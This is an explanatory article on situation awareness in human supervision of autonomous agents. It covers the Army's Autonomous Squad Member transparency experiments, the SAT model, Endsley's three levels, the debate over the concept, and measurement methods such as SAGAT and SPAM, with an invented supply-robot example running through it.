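# Predicted outcomes, uncertainty and situation awareness in human supervision of autonomous agents

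## Human supervision of autonomous agents and the idea of situation awareness

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's knowledge of what is around them, what it means, and what will probably happen next. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the idea to judge whether someone supervising an autonomous agent knows enough to step in when something goes wrong. In a US Army experiment with a simulated robot, supervisors scored highest on understanding the robot (Level 2 SA) and foreseeing its next state (Level 3 SA) when its display included the outcomes the robot predicted for its actions. Adding the robot's uncertainty to the display did not raise scores further. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) first reported the result, and *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous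 Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) gave a longer account with 60 participants.

### A robot that carries supplies

The robot is the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground vehicle that travels with an infantry squad and communicates with it, according to the Army Research Laboratory's release *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018). *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), the researchers' own summary of the work, calls it a "robotic mule". It carries supplies and moves by itself toward a rally point. Its software takes in the surroundings, the results of past actions, the remaining resources and an estimate of what the soldiers are doing. It then ranks competing aims, for example completing the mission now and saving resources for later goals, and selects an action such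 as moving forward, going around an obstacle or seeking cover. It also predicts how that action will affect its resources. Because the robot already makes this forecast as part of its planning, the display's designer only has to decide whether to show it to the supervisor.

A simple invented episode will serve as the example from here on. The robot's battery runs low. It leaves the direct path for a longer but gentler one that uses less power, and as a result it will reach the rally point late. A soldier who is keeping an eye on it has three separate things to know, and they match the three levels in the standard account of SA by the engineer Mica Endsley:

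- Level 1, perception: the battery is low.
- Level 2, comprehension: the robot has taken the detour to save power.
- Level 3, projection: the supplies will arrive late.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) quotes Endsley's definition of situation awareness from a 1988 paper: the perception of elements in the environment, the comprehension of what they mean, and "the projection of their status in the near future". In Endsley's cockpit illustrations, a fighter pilot sees three enemy aircraft close together in a certain place, infers their purpose from their grouping and position, and judges from their behavior how likely they are to attack.

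The levels matter because a supervisor can have one and lack the next, and each gap leads to different mistakes. If the soldier sees the low battery but does not connect it with the detour, the robot looks lost, and the soldier may order it back to the direct path, where the battery dies. A soldier who understands the detour will leave the robot alone, but may not think ahead to the arrival time, and so never warns the squad that its ammunition will be late.

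All three levels are states of the person, not the display, since Endsley defined SA as "a state of knowledge". A soldier may fail to take in a predicted arrival time shown on a display, or may work out the delay from a map with no forecast on it. Researchers dispute how strictly each level depends on the one before. The Army's scheme for agent displays (the SAT model) also uses the numbers 1 to 3, but for types of displayed information, so the two schemes are easy to confuse.

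### Supervisory control and the three tasks

The soldier oversees the robot through supervisory control. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, describes this as a loop in which the person monitors what the agent does, receives feedback, and gives commands for what to do next. The agent does the moment-to-moment work, while the person makes the decisions that call for judgment and, in military settings, usually keeps the final authority. Some writers say that such a person is "on the loop", as opposed to a person "in the loop", who is more directly involved in the work.

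Armed forces want humans to supervise autonomous agents partly because this could reduce the number of people they need. Bhaskara notes that one aim in military aviation is for a single operator to supervise several unmanned vehicles at once. Each vehicle has its own limits and its own changing plan, so the operator soon struggles to attend to them all. The agents are also harder to understand than older machines such as programmable thermostats, which follow fixed rules toward a fixed result. Bhaskara reserves "autonomous" for systems that learn from their environment and direct their own behavior, which makes them harder to predict. (Much of the literature uses "automation" and "agent" for the same things.) The supervisor therefore has to keep working out what an autonomous agent will do next, whereas a thermostat's rules only have to be learned once.

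"Supervision" covers different jobs, and experiments vary in which one they test. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) collected 17 experiments on what happens when an interface reveals more about an agent, and sorted them by what the participants had to do.

| Task | What the participant does | Experiments | The same task with the supply robot |
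|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | Watches the agent and keeps track of it, without intervening | 6 | The soldier follows the detour on a display and cannot change it |
| Responding to proposals | Judges a plan that the agent puts forward | 6 | The robot proposes the detour, and the soldier accepts or rejects it |
| Supervising with the power to take over | Watches the agent and operates by hand when necessary | 5 | The robot starts the detour, and the soldier can stop it and steer |

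In the proposal experiments, participants, for example, chose between plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles, or accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart. Tasks in the takeover experiments ranged from running a simulated nuclear plant, which licensed operators did, to putting a simple robot back on its track each time it strayed. Other participants only monitored an agent, which was a self-driving car, an automated wingman in a combat flight, or the Autonomous Squad Member.

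The Army experiment used a monitoring task, which limits what its result can mean. Participants followed the robot on its display and watched a virtual environment for threats, but their understanding of the robot had no effect on what it did. The experiment could therefore show whether they knew what the robot was doing, but not whether they would have stopped it at the right moment. The Army has a more active use in mind. Boyce and colleagues begin their report with a soldier whose body-mounted display starts to flash. Mortar fire has recently hit the path ahead, and a rock ledge protects another path, so the soldier waves the squad onto the safer one. The soldier turns knowledge into a decision within seconds, a step that a monitoring task leaves out. It may matter that van de Merwe and colleagues, when they sum up where revealing more about an agent looks promising, name proposal and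 takeover tasks but not monitoring.

### Why awareness falls as automation improves

A better robot is in one way easier to supervise, since it needs help less often. But Endsley's review *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more autonomy designers add to a system, and the more reliable and robust it becomes, the lower the situation awareness of the people overseeing it and the less likely they are to be able to take over when they have to.

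In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions, and studied what people did after it failed. Low SA was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem and had proposed several causes: lapses of vigilance, complacency, a change in the feedback people receive, and a shift from active to passive processing of information. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift to passive processing most likely caused the loss of SA. They also found that the loss depended on how much control the person kept.

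A soldier who steers the supply robot by remote control has to read the battery gauge and the map to pick a path, and so gains Level 1 and Level 2 SA without trying. Once the robot picks its own path, the soldier no longer has to read either. The gauge may still be on the screen, but checking it is now a separate task, and after fifty uneventful trips that task has no visible benefit.

Complacency makes the problem worse. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, the Army report that introduced the SAT model, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) warn of two errors people make when they rely too much on automation. In an error of omission, the supervisor misses a problem because the automation raised no alert. In an error of commission, the supervisor goes along with the automation despite signs that it is wrong. In both cases the supervisor fails to check the automation, yet Bhaskara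 points out that automation requires more human monitoring as it takes on more responsibility.

A loss of situation awareness can end badly even when the machine has not broken down. Slides from 2000 by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on approach to Strasbourg as a possible case of lost mode awareness, meaning that the crew did not know which setting the automation was in. They may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the automation carried out its instruction correctly, but the crew misunderstood what it was doing. A supervisor has to keep track of the state of the automation as well as the aircraft, or of the robot as well as the terrain.

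The supervisory role itself, rather than operator carelessness, seems to produce these problems. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class supervisory control and the monitoring of automated systems as forms of out-of-the-loop performance in their own right. On that view, any supervisor starts at a disadvantage. The remedy in their title is to automate less, so that the person keeps a share of the task and stays practised at it. This gives up some of the benefit of automation, especially where one operator must supervise many vehicles.

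### Seeing into an agent

The other remedy leaves the agent's autonomy alone and changes what the supervisor can see. Van de Merwe and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on feedback, argue that people may fall out of the loop less because of the automation itself than because it gives them poor information. If so, a better display could restore some awareness without reducing the automation's benefits. They call this possibility a "free lunch" and treat it as a question for experiments. One reason to doubt it is that a fuller display takes more reading. Chen and colleagues expected the supervisor's workload to rise with the amount of information, unless good graphics and ready-made forecasts reduced the effort.

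This remedy is called transparency, a word engineers also use for nearly the opposite. In remote operation, a "transparent" system is one the user stops noticing. Someone who drives a robot through a fast video link and responsive controls feels present at the robot's location. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this "seeing-through". The transparency relevant to supervision is "seeing-into", in which the interface deliberately draws attention to the agent and shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. For the supply robot, a camera feed so good that the soldier forgets the vehicle would provide seeing-through, while a panel with the battery level, the reason for the detour and the predicted delay would provide seeing-into.

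Chen and colleagues define transparency as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Bhaskara at one point defines it as the operator's awareness of those things. Under the second definition, asking whether transparency improves awareness is circular, so there is nothing to test. If transparency is a property of the interface, an experimenter can vary it and measure the operator's situation awareness separately.

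More transparency does not necessarily increase trust. A soldier who can see that a robot's forecasts are usually wrong should trust it less, and Chen and colleagues count that as a success for the display. They want the supervisor's trust to match the agent's reliability, so that the supervisor leaves the agent alone when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

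## What separates Level 2 from Level 3, in the person and on the display

Comprehension (Level 2 SA) concerns the present and projection (Level 3 SA) concerns the future, but the two are harder to separate when a supervisor is trying to understand an agent that plans. The supply robot leaves the direct path because its software predicts that the battery would run out there, so anyone who knows why the robot turned also knows something about what the software predicts.

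### Understanding the present and running it forward

The idea of SA came from air combat, where it had several definitions before Endsley's. *A Theory of Situation Assessment* lists two of them beside hers. In 1982 Tolk and Keether described SA as the ability to envision where both sides' aircraft and the surface threats are now and will be later. Their definition combines present and future but does not mention understanding what they mean. In 1986 McKinnon listed what a pilot should know: where friendly and enemy aircraft are and what they are doing, what the pilot's own flight knows and can do, what other flights know and intend, and what information is missing. Endsley's 1988 definition does not mention aircraft, so researchers can apply it to a soldier and a robot. It also makes comprehension a separate level between perception and projection. It does not separately include McKinnon's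 last item, knowing that information is missing, which designers of agent displays later had to add as uncertainty.

In Endsley's fuller 1995 theory, comprehension means combining the things a person perceives and judging them against that person's goals. Suppose the robot has a quarter of its battery left and two kilometers to go, with a steep hill on the direct path. A soldier who reads all of this correctly has Level 1 SA. The soldier reaches Level 2 by putting these facts together and seeing that the charge is too low for the hill. That judgment also depends on the goal. If the squad plans to camp at the foot of the hill and recharge the robot there, the same charge is not a problem. A beginner can therefore read every gauge as accurately as an expert and still miss what the readings mean.

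Projection also needs a mental model, a person's working idea of how something behaves. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research on how people use such models to describe and predict the world. The soldier's model of the robot might include that hills drain its battery quickly, that it moves slowly on gravel, and that it looks for another path when power runs short. To project, the soldier applies this model to the present situation. The robot is low on power and has taken a gravel track, so it will move slowly and arrive late. A projection can go wrong because the soldier misunderstands the present situation or because the model is wrong. For example, a new soldier can know that the robot is on the gravel to save power and still expect it on time, because nobody has mentioned how slow it is on gravel.

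A person can also predict an outcome without understanding it. Someone who has watched the robot take the gravel track twenty times and arrive late each time can predict the delay without knowing why it happens. That prediction will fail when the robot takes the same track to hide under the trees from an enemy vehicle. A person who knows the reason has a better chance of predicting correctly in a case they have not seen before.

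In Endsley's theory, a novice relies on working memory, the small store in which people hold whatever they are thinking about, to take in new readings, combine them, project them and decide what to do. A soldier who is also scanning a tree line for threats has little of it to spare. Experts get around this limit by using patterns in long-term memory, called schemata. Chen and colleagues mention a comparison of chess players in which experts could draw on remembered patterns and search strategies more than novices could. An experienced soldier may likewise recognize a low-battery detour as one familiar event and immediately expect its usual result, a late arrival. Comprehension and projection are almost a single act for that soldier, while a beginner has to work out each of them.

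Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, relates the distinction between working memory and long-term memory to how fast the situation changes. A battery that drains over an hour leaves time to learn its level and update it occasionally, but the positions of people under fire go out of date within seconds. Wickens also describes Level 3 as important and difficult, and distinguishes SA from choice and action, so a soldier can foresee the late arrival exactly and still make a bad decision about it.

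### A question for each level

The difference between the levels is easiest to see in questions that somebody might put to the soldier during the detour.

| SA level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, perception | How much charge does the robot have left? | About a quarter |
| Level 2, comprehension | What is the robot saving by taking this track? | Power, at the cost of time |
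| Level 3, projection | Will the supplies reach the rally point on time? | No, they will be about ten minutes late |

"Why is it turning?" is harder to classify. A question about a reason suggests Level 2, and "to save power" is a Level 2 answer. But a soldier could also correctly answer "because the battery would die on the hill", which is a projection of what would happen if the robot did not turn. Both answers explain the same decision, so an experimenter who wrote the question to test comprehension would presumably have to accept both.

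The display also affects what the question tests. If the screen shows the words "saving power", the soldier can answer correctly by repeating them, which takes perception and a few seconds of memory. Without those words, the soldier has to infer the answer from the battery and the slope. The same question can therefore test comprehension with one display and little more than reading with another, which is a problem for experiments that compare displays by asking the same questions about each.

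Agents that make forecasts complicate the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3. Suppose the display predicts arrival at 14:10, but the soldier has just heard by radio that a bridge on the gravel track is down. The soldier can report the robot's forecast correctly and also know that it is wrong. Knowing the forecast is part of understanding the robot, so it arguably belongs to Level 2. Level 3 SA is knowing what will actually happen, which here is that the robot will not arrive by that route. If the agent's forecasts are always right in an experiment, the same answer is correct at both levels, and researchers cannot distinguish a supervisor who foresees events from one who trusts the display.

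### Comprehension can fall while perception holds

The navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris is evidence that one level of SA can decline in practice without another, so the levels are more than a way of sorting questions. People who used automation perceived the basic facts of the task about as well as those who navigated by hand, but they comprehended less of what those facts meant.

This pattern fits better with the shift to passive processing that Endsley and Kiris blamed than with inattention as the main cause. People given a finished route can look at the facts without combining them, which they would have to do to choose a route themselves. If they had stopped looking, they should have lost the facts first, and their understanding along with them.

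Adding gauges to the display may not help, since the supervisor can already read the existing ones but doesn't see how their readings are connected. The designer could have the supervisor do more of the work, as Kaber and Endsley proposed, or have the agent display the connection directly. The experiment gives only limited support for either choice, because its 1995 expert system was very different from a robot that replans as it travels, and because the link between low SA and slow decisions after the failure doesn't prove that low SA made people slow.

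### Does situation awareness explain anything?

That last doubt is part of a long argument over whether SA can be a cause of anything. Suppose the soldier orders the robot back onto the steep path, the battery dies, and an investigator concludes that the soldier had lost situation awareness. The investigator has inferred the loss from the bad order and then used it to explain that same order. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned against this circular reasoning, in which SA causes itself, and called SA in that role "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer". Flach did not object to using SA to describe a phenomenon, since this could lead researchers to look for causal links between the design of a human-machine system and its performance.

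Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized the use of folk models, a term they took from the philosopher Stephen Stich for common-sense explanations that a science has adopted without justification. They argued that these models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no observation could refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Their example was complacency about automation, but Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015) count SA among their targets in *Situation awareness*, an editorial that opened a journal debate on the subject. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that human factors researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. For the supply robot, that would mean recording whether and how quickly the soldier stops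 a bad detour, instead of asking what the soldier understood.

The dispute also has a moral side. In the 2015 debate, Dekker associated SA with a culture that blames individuals and ignores faults in the system around them. Human Factors 101's online guide *Situation awareness* similarly complains that "loss of situation awareness" has become almost a synonym for "human error" in accident reports. It repeats the safety expert Trevor Kletz's view that blaming an incident on human error is about as useful as blaming a fall on gravity.

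Wickens and two co-authors replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008, citing the large body of experiments on SA, workload and trust. They argued that researchers can define SA by a measuring procedure and distinguish it from attention, memory and workload. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley reviewed the criticisms of the three-level model and attributed them to misreadings. Endsley's levels are steps up in quality, and people can move between them in either direction, but one misreading is that they form a fixed sequence in which a person must finish perceiving before beginning to understand. A soldier who knows the robot well may see it turn onto the gravel, conclude that the battery must be low, and only then look at the gauge. In this case, comprehension guides what the soldier perceives next. Carsten and Vanderhaegen report that Endsley also rejected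 the charge about blame and defended SA as a way to find faults in a system's design.

In the same 2015 debate, Salmon, Walker and Stanton wanted to keep the term but study SA as something spread across all the people and equipment in a system rather than in one person. On that view, the soldier doesn't need to know the battery level as long as the robot's software has it and the information reaches whoever needs it in time. The idea suits a large control room, but it helps less when a lone supervisor must decide whether to overrule the machine, because the machine's share of the awareness is in doubt.

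The circularity objection seems right about accident reports, where one event is often both the evidence and the thing to explain. It is much weaker against an experiment that changes the display, asks questions with known answers, and separately records what people do, because SA and the performance it might explain are then measured from different evidence. The Army experiment did the first two of these for the robot. It treated SA as an effect of the display, which Flach allows. Dekker and Hollnagel's alternative would have been of little use there, because participants only monitored the robot and could not stop it, which left almost no performance with the robot to record.

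Their complaint about labels is harder to dismiss. "Level 2 SA rose" means that people answered more questions of a certain kind correctly, so readers learn little from it unless they know what the questions were. One response is to define SA as whatever the test measures. Dekker attributes this position to de Winter in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), but finds it unsatisfactory because a concept defined this way can be consistent with itself without corresponding to anything in the world.

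### What the SAT model puts on the display

While this argument went on, the Army Research Laboratory needed a practical list of what an agent's display should contain. In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to meet that need. The right-hand column here is invented for the supply robot, and a real display would show much of its content as symbols.

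| SAT level | What the agent displays | Supply robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAT 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Battery at 25 percent; going to the rally point by the gravel track |
| SAT 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it takes into account | Saving power comes before saving time; the hill needs more charge than is left |
| SAT 3 | Its projection of the future: predicted consequences, chances of success or failure, and the uncertainty of these projections | Arrival ten minutes late with 8 percent charge; likely to succeed; delay could be five to twenty minutes |

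Besides Endsley's theory, the model draws on a computer science framework for building agents out of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true about its surroundings, desires are the outcomes it pursues, and intentions are the plans it has settled on. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, place the robot's desires and intentions at SAT 1 and the beliefs that connect them at SAT 2. This is useful in practice when engineers build an agent this way, because the items for the display already exist as separate parts of its software.

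The model's other source is John Lee and Katrina See's account of trust, which holds that people base their trust in a machine on its purpose, process and performance. Chen and colleagues explain purpose as whether people are using the machine for what its designer intended, process as whether its algorithm suits the task, and performance as its reliability, predictability and capability. For instance, an operator might know that an unmanned vehicle is unreliable on certain terrain but marks threats accurately with a laser pointer. Lee later proposed that a display should show all three, with their history, in a simple graphical form that does not overload the operator.

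Cha and colleagues list purpose, process and performance under SAT 1, then list purpose again under SAT 2, beside belief, and the history of performance under SAT 3. That history describes the past, but it helps a supervisor judge how much to believe the next forecast. These overlaps suggest that assigning an item to a level is partly a matter of judgment, so two experiments could both add "SAT 2 information" and show people different things.

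Judging by an earlier scheme that Bhaskara compares with the SAT model, forecasts are the model's most distinctive part. In 2013 Joseph Lyons divided what a robot should communicate about itself into its purpose, its current task, its way of analyzing a problem and its view of the environment. Bhaskara describes the task category as covering the robot's goals, progress, capabilities and tendency to make errors. A supervisor could piece together a forecast from these, but Lyons has no separate category for the expected results of the robot's next action, whereas the SAT model gives them their own level.

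### Displays, minds and the independence of the levels

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* pairs each SAT level with the SA level it is meant to support: perception for SAT 1, comprehension for SAT 2, and projection for SAT 3. The pairing reflects how designers expect people to use the information, but people may not use it that way. A soldier can read "saving power comes before saving time" and repeat it word for word without connecting it to the gravel track. The soldier then has little more than Level 1 SA, even though the display shows SAT 2 information.

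The levels also relate to one another differently in the two schemes. Chen and colleagues describe the SA levels as cumulative, with projection built on comprehension and comprehension on perception. (Endsley's later reply about sequence loosens this claim but doesn't abandon it.) Chen and colleagues meant the SAT levels as independent aspects of an agent, and thought a display might not need all of them. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. If the robot proposes to cross an open road and predicts twenty seconds of exposure, the soldier can say yes or no without an explanation of how the software weighs cover against speed.

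Without SAT 2, the supervisor cannot check the agent's reasoning. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an agent whose plan respects three constraints, one of which does not matter for the mission. A supervisor with intelligence reports that the agent lacks could tell it to ignore that constraint, but only if the display shows that the agent is using it. A forecast would not expose the error, because the plan's predicted results may be quite accurate even when a better plan is available. SAT 1 and SAT 3 may therefore be enough for deciding on the proposed plan, but too little for a supervisor whose job includes improving it.

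### Outcomes and uncertainty in one level

The original SAT 3 combines predicted outcomes with information about uncertainty. A predicted outcome is a claim about the future, such as "ten minutes late", while uncertainty information indicates how far to rely on a claim. The 2018 paper justifies keeping them together because a projection depends on many factors whose outcomes nobody knows precisely. That is a reasonable description of forecasts, but combining the two makes experimental results hard to interpret. If scores rise when the whole of SAT 3 appears on the screen, nobody can tell whether the outcomes or the uncertainty information helped, or whether one helped and the other hindered.

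Uncertainty can also concern the present. A robot may be unable to tell from its sensors whether a shape ahead is a vehicle or a rock. That uncertainty is about the robot's current surroundings, which belong to SAT 1 in the model. Cha and colleagues list uncertainty under SAT 3 but also give it its own section, with examples that include uncertainty about a sensor's reading, an object's position and its identity. McKinnon's pilot had to know what information was missing about the present as much as about the future.

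The Army's researchers dealt with the problem by splitting Level 3 for the experiment. Their SAT 1+2+3 display included predicted outcomes without uncertainty, and SAT 1+2+3+U added the uncertainty. Most of what we can learn about forecasts from the experiment depends on this split. Adding uncertainty produced no further gain, but this is weak evidence about whether giving the soldier a range for the arrival time would help, because the added uncertainty appeared on the symbols for what the robot perceived around it.

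### From one-way to two-way transparency

In the 2014 model, information flows only from the agent to the person. By 2018 the Army researchers had come to think of future agents more as teammates than as tools, and they expanded the model to include what they call bidirectional transparency. Each side should be able to see the factors behind the other's decisions and correct those that are wrong. Lyons had already asked for part of this in 2013. Bhaskara reports that in Lyons's scheme the robot communicates its understanding of who is responsible for which task and of the human's state, such as whether the person is tired or distressed.

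The Autonomous Squad Member displayed its classification of what the soldiers were doing. If the robot has classed the squad as resting when the squad is about to move, a soldier who sees this on the display can explain why the robot has halted. The supervisor therefore has to comprehend the robot's classification of the squad as well, because the robot acts partly on it. In the version the experimenters tested, the soldier could notice a mistaken classification but not correct it. The researchers planned to add controls that would let a person, for example, change the priority of the agent's constraints.

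### Why a forecast might reveal a reason

In the Army experiment, both comprehension and projection rose when the display showed predicted outcomes. If SAT levels paired strictly with SA levels, predicted outcomes would be expected to improve only projection. One hypothesis is that a forecast lets the supervisor work out the reason for an action.

In the belief-desire-intention framework, an agent picks an action because it believes the action will bring about something it is built to pursue. A supervisor who sees the action and its expected results can therefore reason backward to the aim. For example, the soldier sees the robot turn onto a longer track and sees a forecast of low power use and a late arrival. Arriving late would not be a design goal, so the robot probably turned to save power. A label such as "priority: resources" names the aim in the abstract, while the forecast shows what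 the robot gains and loses by the detour.

If forecasts help by letting a soldier infer the robot's reasons, they should help only when they distinguish between possible reasons. "Ten minutes late" is equally consistent with saving power, avoiding the enemy and going round a fallen tree, but a predicted saving in power narrows the possibilities. Forecasts could also mislead, because some of an action's effects are unintended. If the robot had taken the gentle track to protect a fragile load, the display would still predict a saving in power, and a soldier who reasoned backward from it would confidently give the wrong explanation.

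The forecasts may instead have just given people a second chance to notice something the reasoning display had already shown them, or some of the comprehension questions may have been answerable directly from the forecast. The Army experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because every display with predicted outcomes also included the robot's reasoning. A better test would use a display with SAT 1 and SAT 3 but no SAT 2, the combination Chen and colleagues suggested for an operator in a hurry. If soldiers could explain the detour from the robot's status and forecasts, but not from its status alone, they would have to be getting the reason from the forecasts.

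## How situation awareness is measured and used to judge a display

An experimenter who wants to know whether soldiers can work out the reason for the detour from the robot's forecasts has to ask them. The result depends on when the questions come, whether the display is still visible, and how the experimenter marks the answers. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, drew on 14 earlier reviews and counted 38 tools for measuring SA. Three of them come up repeatedly in research on agent displays:

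- Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT): the experimenter stops the task, hides the displays, and asks questions that have known answers.
- Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM): the experimenter asks while the task runs and the displays stay visible, and times the replies.
- Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART): people rate their own awareness after the task.

Moens and colleagues found the most evidence for SAGAT and recommend it as current best practice.

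### Stopping the task to ask: SAGAT

Endsley introduced SAGAT in 1988. To choose the questions, researchers start with a goal-directed task analysis, in which experts name the main goals of a job and researchers work out what a person must know to reach each one. One of the soldier's goals is to get the supplies to the rally point on time. To judge the detour, the soldier must know the robot's charge, what it is saving and when it will arrive, which gives one question for each SA level. For *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, a trial with intensive care teams, researchers wrote 13 questions for one simulated emergency and 26 for another, which they split between two freezes.

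According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the questions should be clear, ask about something the operator needs to know, not call for an opinion, and have answers that are easy to judge right or wrong. An experimenter could therefore ask "Does the robot have enough charge for the hill?" but not "Is the robot doing well?"

The participant then does the task in a simulator. The experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the screens at an unpredictable moment, because participants who knew when the freeze was coming could memorize the display just before it. Participants answer the questions from what they knew when the screens went blank, and then the task resumes. The simulator logs the true state at the freeze, so the experimenter can mark each answer against it. Finally, the experimenter compares the displays separately for each SA level, or even for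 each question.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used SAGAT to test a headset display that shows a fleet of drones as small models over a miniature city. Six experienced pilots supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting buildings. The experimenters froze each seven-minute session three times: during normal flight, during a GPS fault, and when a GPS fault coincided with drones returning to land. They hid the display and asked two sets of questions, slightly shortened here.

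| SA level | Progress of the mission | State of the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, perception | Which buildings have drones working on them? | How many drones have stopped working automatically? |
| Level 2, comprehension | How many buildings have finished surfaces? | Why has each of these drones stopped? |
| Level 3, projection | If nothing changes, which building will the fleet finish next? | If nothing changes, how many drones will probably stop in the next minute? |

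Some of these questions may not test the level they are meant to test. When a drone stops for lack of GPS, the display shows a notice with the cause, so a pilot could answer the Level 2 question by remembering the notice. The pilots had also practiced with the technique and answered the same questions in every session, which gave them a reason to watch for the answers. A larger pool of questions would reduce that problem but would take longer to write and ask.

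### Marking an answer that is partly right

Some questions have a list for an answer, and a person may get only part of it right. For these, Xu and colleagues divided the number of answers that were both given and true by the number that were given or true:

score = shared answers / all answers given or true

Suppose the experimenter asks which problems the supply robot has, and the correct answer is battery and communications. A soldier replies "battery and terrain". One problem (battery) is in both answers, and three (battery, communications and terrain) are in at least one, so the score is 1/3.

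| Soldier's reply | Shared | Given or true | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, communications | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Battery, communications, terrain | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Battery | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Battery, terrain | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Terrain | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The rule lowers the score for problems the soldier leaves out or invents. If the experimenter counted only the true problems a soldier named, anyone could get full marks by listing every problem a robot can have. All-or-nothing marking would give no credit for a partly correct answer, so "battery" would score no better than "terrain".

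Guessing can still raise a soldier's expected score. A soldier who is sure about the battery and knows that there is one more problem scores 1/2 by stopping there. Adding a guess brings the score to 1 if it is right and 1/3 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one in four. The rule also treats all errors alike, so overlooking a communications failure lowers the score as much as overlooking a minor fault, although the communications failure could lead to the loss of the robot.

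### Marking a prediction

For projection, Xu and colleagues scored each prediction 0 or 1 instead of using the overlap rule. The score depended on whether the prediction fitted the reason the pilot gave for it.

The limits of the simulator's log help to explain the change. At the moment of the freeze, the log contains the true state of every drone, but not which building the fleet will finish next. The experimenters could not simply wait to see, because pilots could send drones to other buildings after the freeze and so affect the outcome. The question therefore included the condition "if nothing changes", so it described a future that might never happen, but the experimenters could judge the pilot's reasoning immediately.

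Such a score comes closer to measuring reasoning than foresight. A pilot who misremembers which building is nearly done can score 1 by drawing a sensible conclusion from that mistake, while one who names the right building without a coherent reason scores 0. Someone also has to judge whether the reasoning is coherent, which makes the score less objective, and objectivity is part of SAGAT's appeal.

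Scoring a prediction against the actual outcome can also be unfair. Suppose the supply robot has a 70 percent chance of arriving late, and one soldier predicts that it will be late while another predicts that it will be on time. If it happens to arrive on time, the first soldier gets the lower mark despite having judged better. Such luck evens out over hundreds of predictions, but a participant in a SAGAT study may make only a few. If the whole task is simulated, an experimenter could run many copies of the simulation forward from the freeze, without any intervention, and compare the soldier's estimate of the chance of delay with the share of runs in which the robot was late.

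One research group has tried two other ways around the problem. *Will You Be Aware?* (Qu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dropped projection questions because they are often vague and hard to validate. Participants gave chest compressions to a mannequin while an augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on the wearer's view, guided their depth and rate. Partway through, the mannequin began to bleed or vomit. The experimenters then darkened the headset and asked participants what had happened, what it meant, and what they planned to do. They compared each plan with what an observer had seen the participant do.

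An observer can check a plan, but a plan is a decision rather than a projection. Someone may foresee that a patient will choke without knowing the right first aid. However, the questions about meaning and plans made little difference to the results. The researchers rated awareness as poor in 24 of 60 trials, and in 19 of those the participant had already failed at perception.

*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026), the group's next study, measured projection again. Thirty people walked through an obstacle course while a robot dog scouted ahead for places where they had tasks to do. A researcher steered the robot along a fixed route on a fixed schedule, so "Which region of the room will the robot go to next?" had a definite answer. Another question asked whether the robot could collide with the participant if the participant stood still, so the answer didn't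 depend on the participant's own choices. This design makes projection much easier to score, but it requires a robot that never changes its plan. Predicting the next move of an agent that replans, as the supply robot does, may be a different skill.

### Asking while the task runs: SPAM

Francis Durso and colleagues designed SPAM for tasks that an experimenter cannot or does not want to stop. The participant gets a signal that a question is waiting and can delay the question until a suitable moment. Once the participant accepts, the experimenter asks one question, such as "Will the robot reach the rally point on time?", and records how long a correct answer takes. The displays stay visible throughout.

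This procedure does not require people to keep everything in their heads. One soldier already knows that the robot will be late and answers at once. Another has not memorized the arrival time but knows that it depends on the slope and the charge, glances at both, and answers after four seconds. A third has lost track of the robot and has to search the whole screen. All three may answer correctly, so the experimenter usually learns more from the response time than from the answer.

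But that time also depends on how fast the person reads, how crowded the display is and how busy the person is with other work. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM scores correlate with workload, so it is hard to tell whether a slow answer reflects low awareness or high workload. Postponing questions also biases the results. A soldier who comes under fire will put the question off until things are calm, and the answer then describes the soldier's awareness at that later time. SPAM is therefore most likely to miss the moments when a supervisor is most likely to lose track of an agent.

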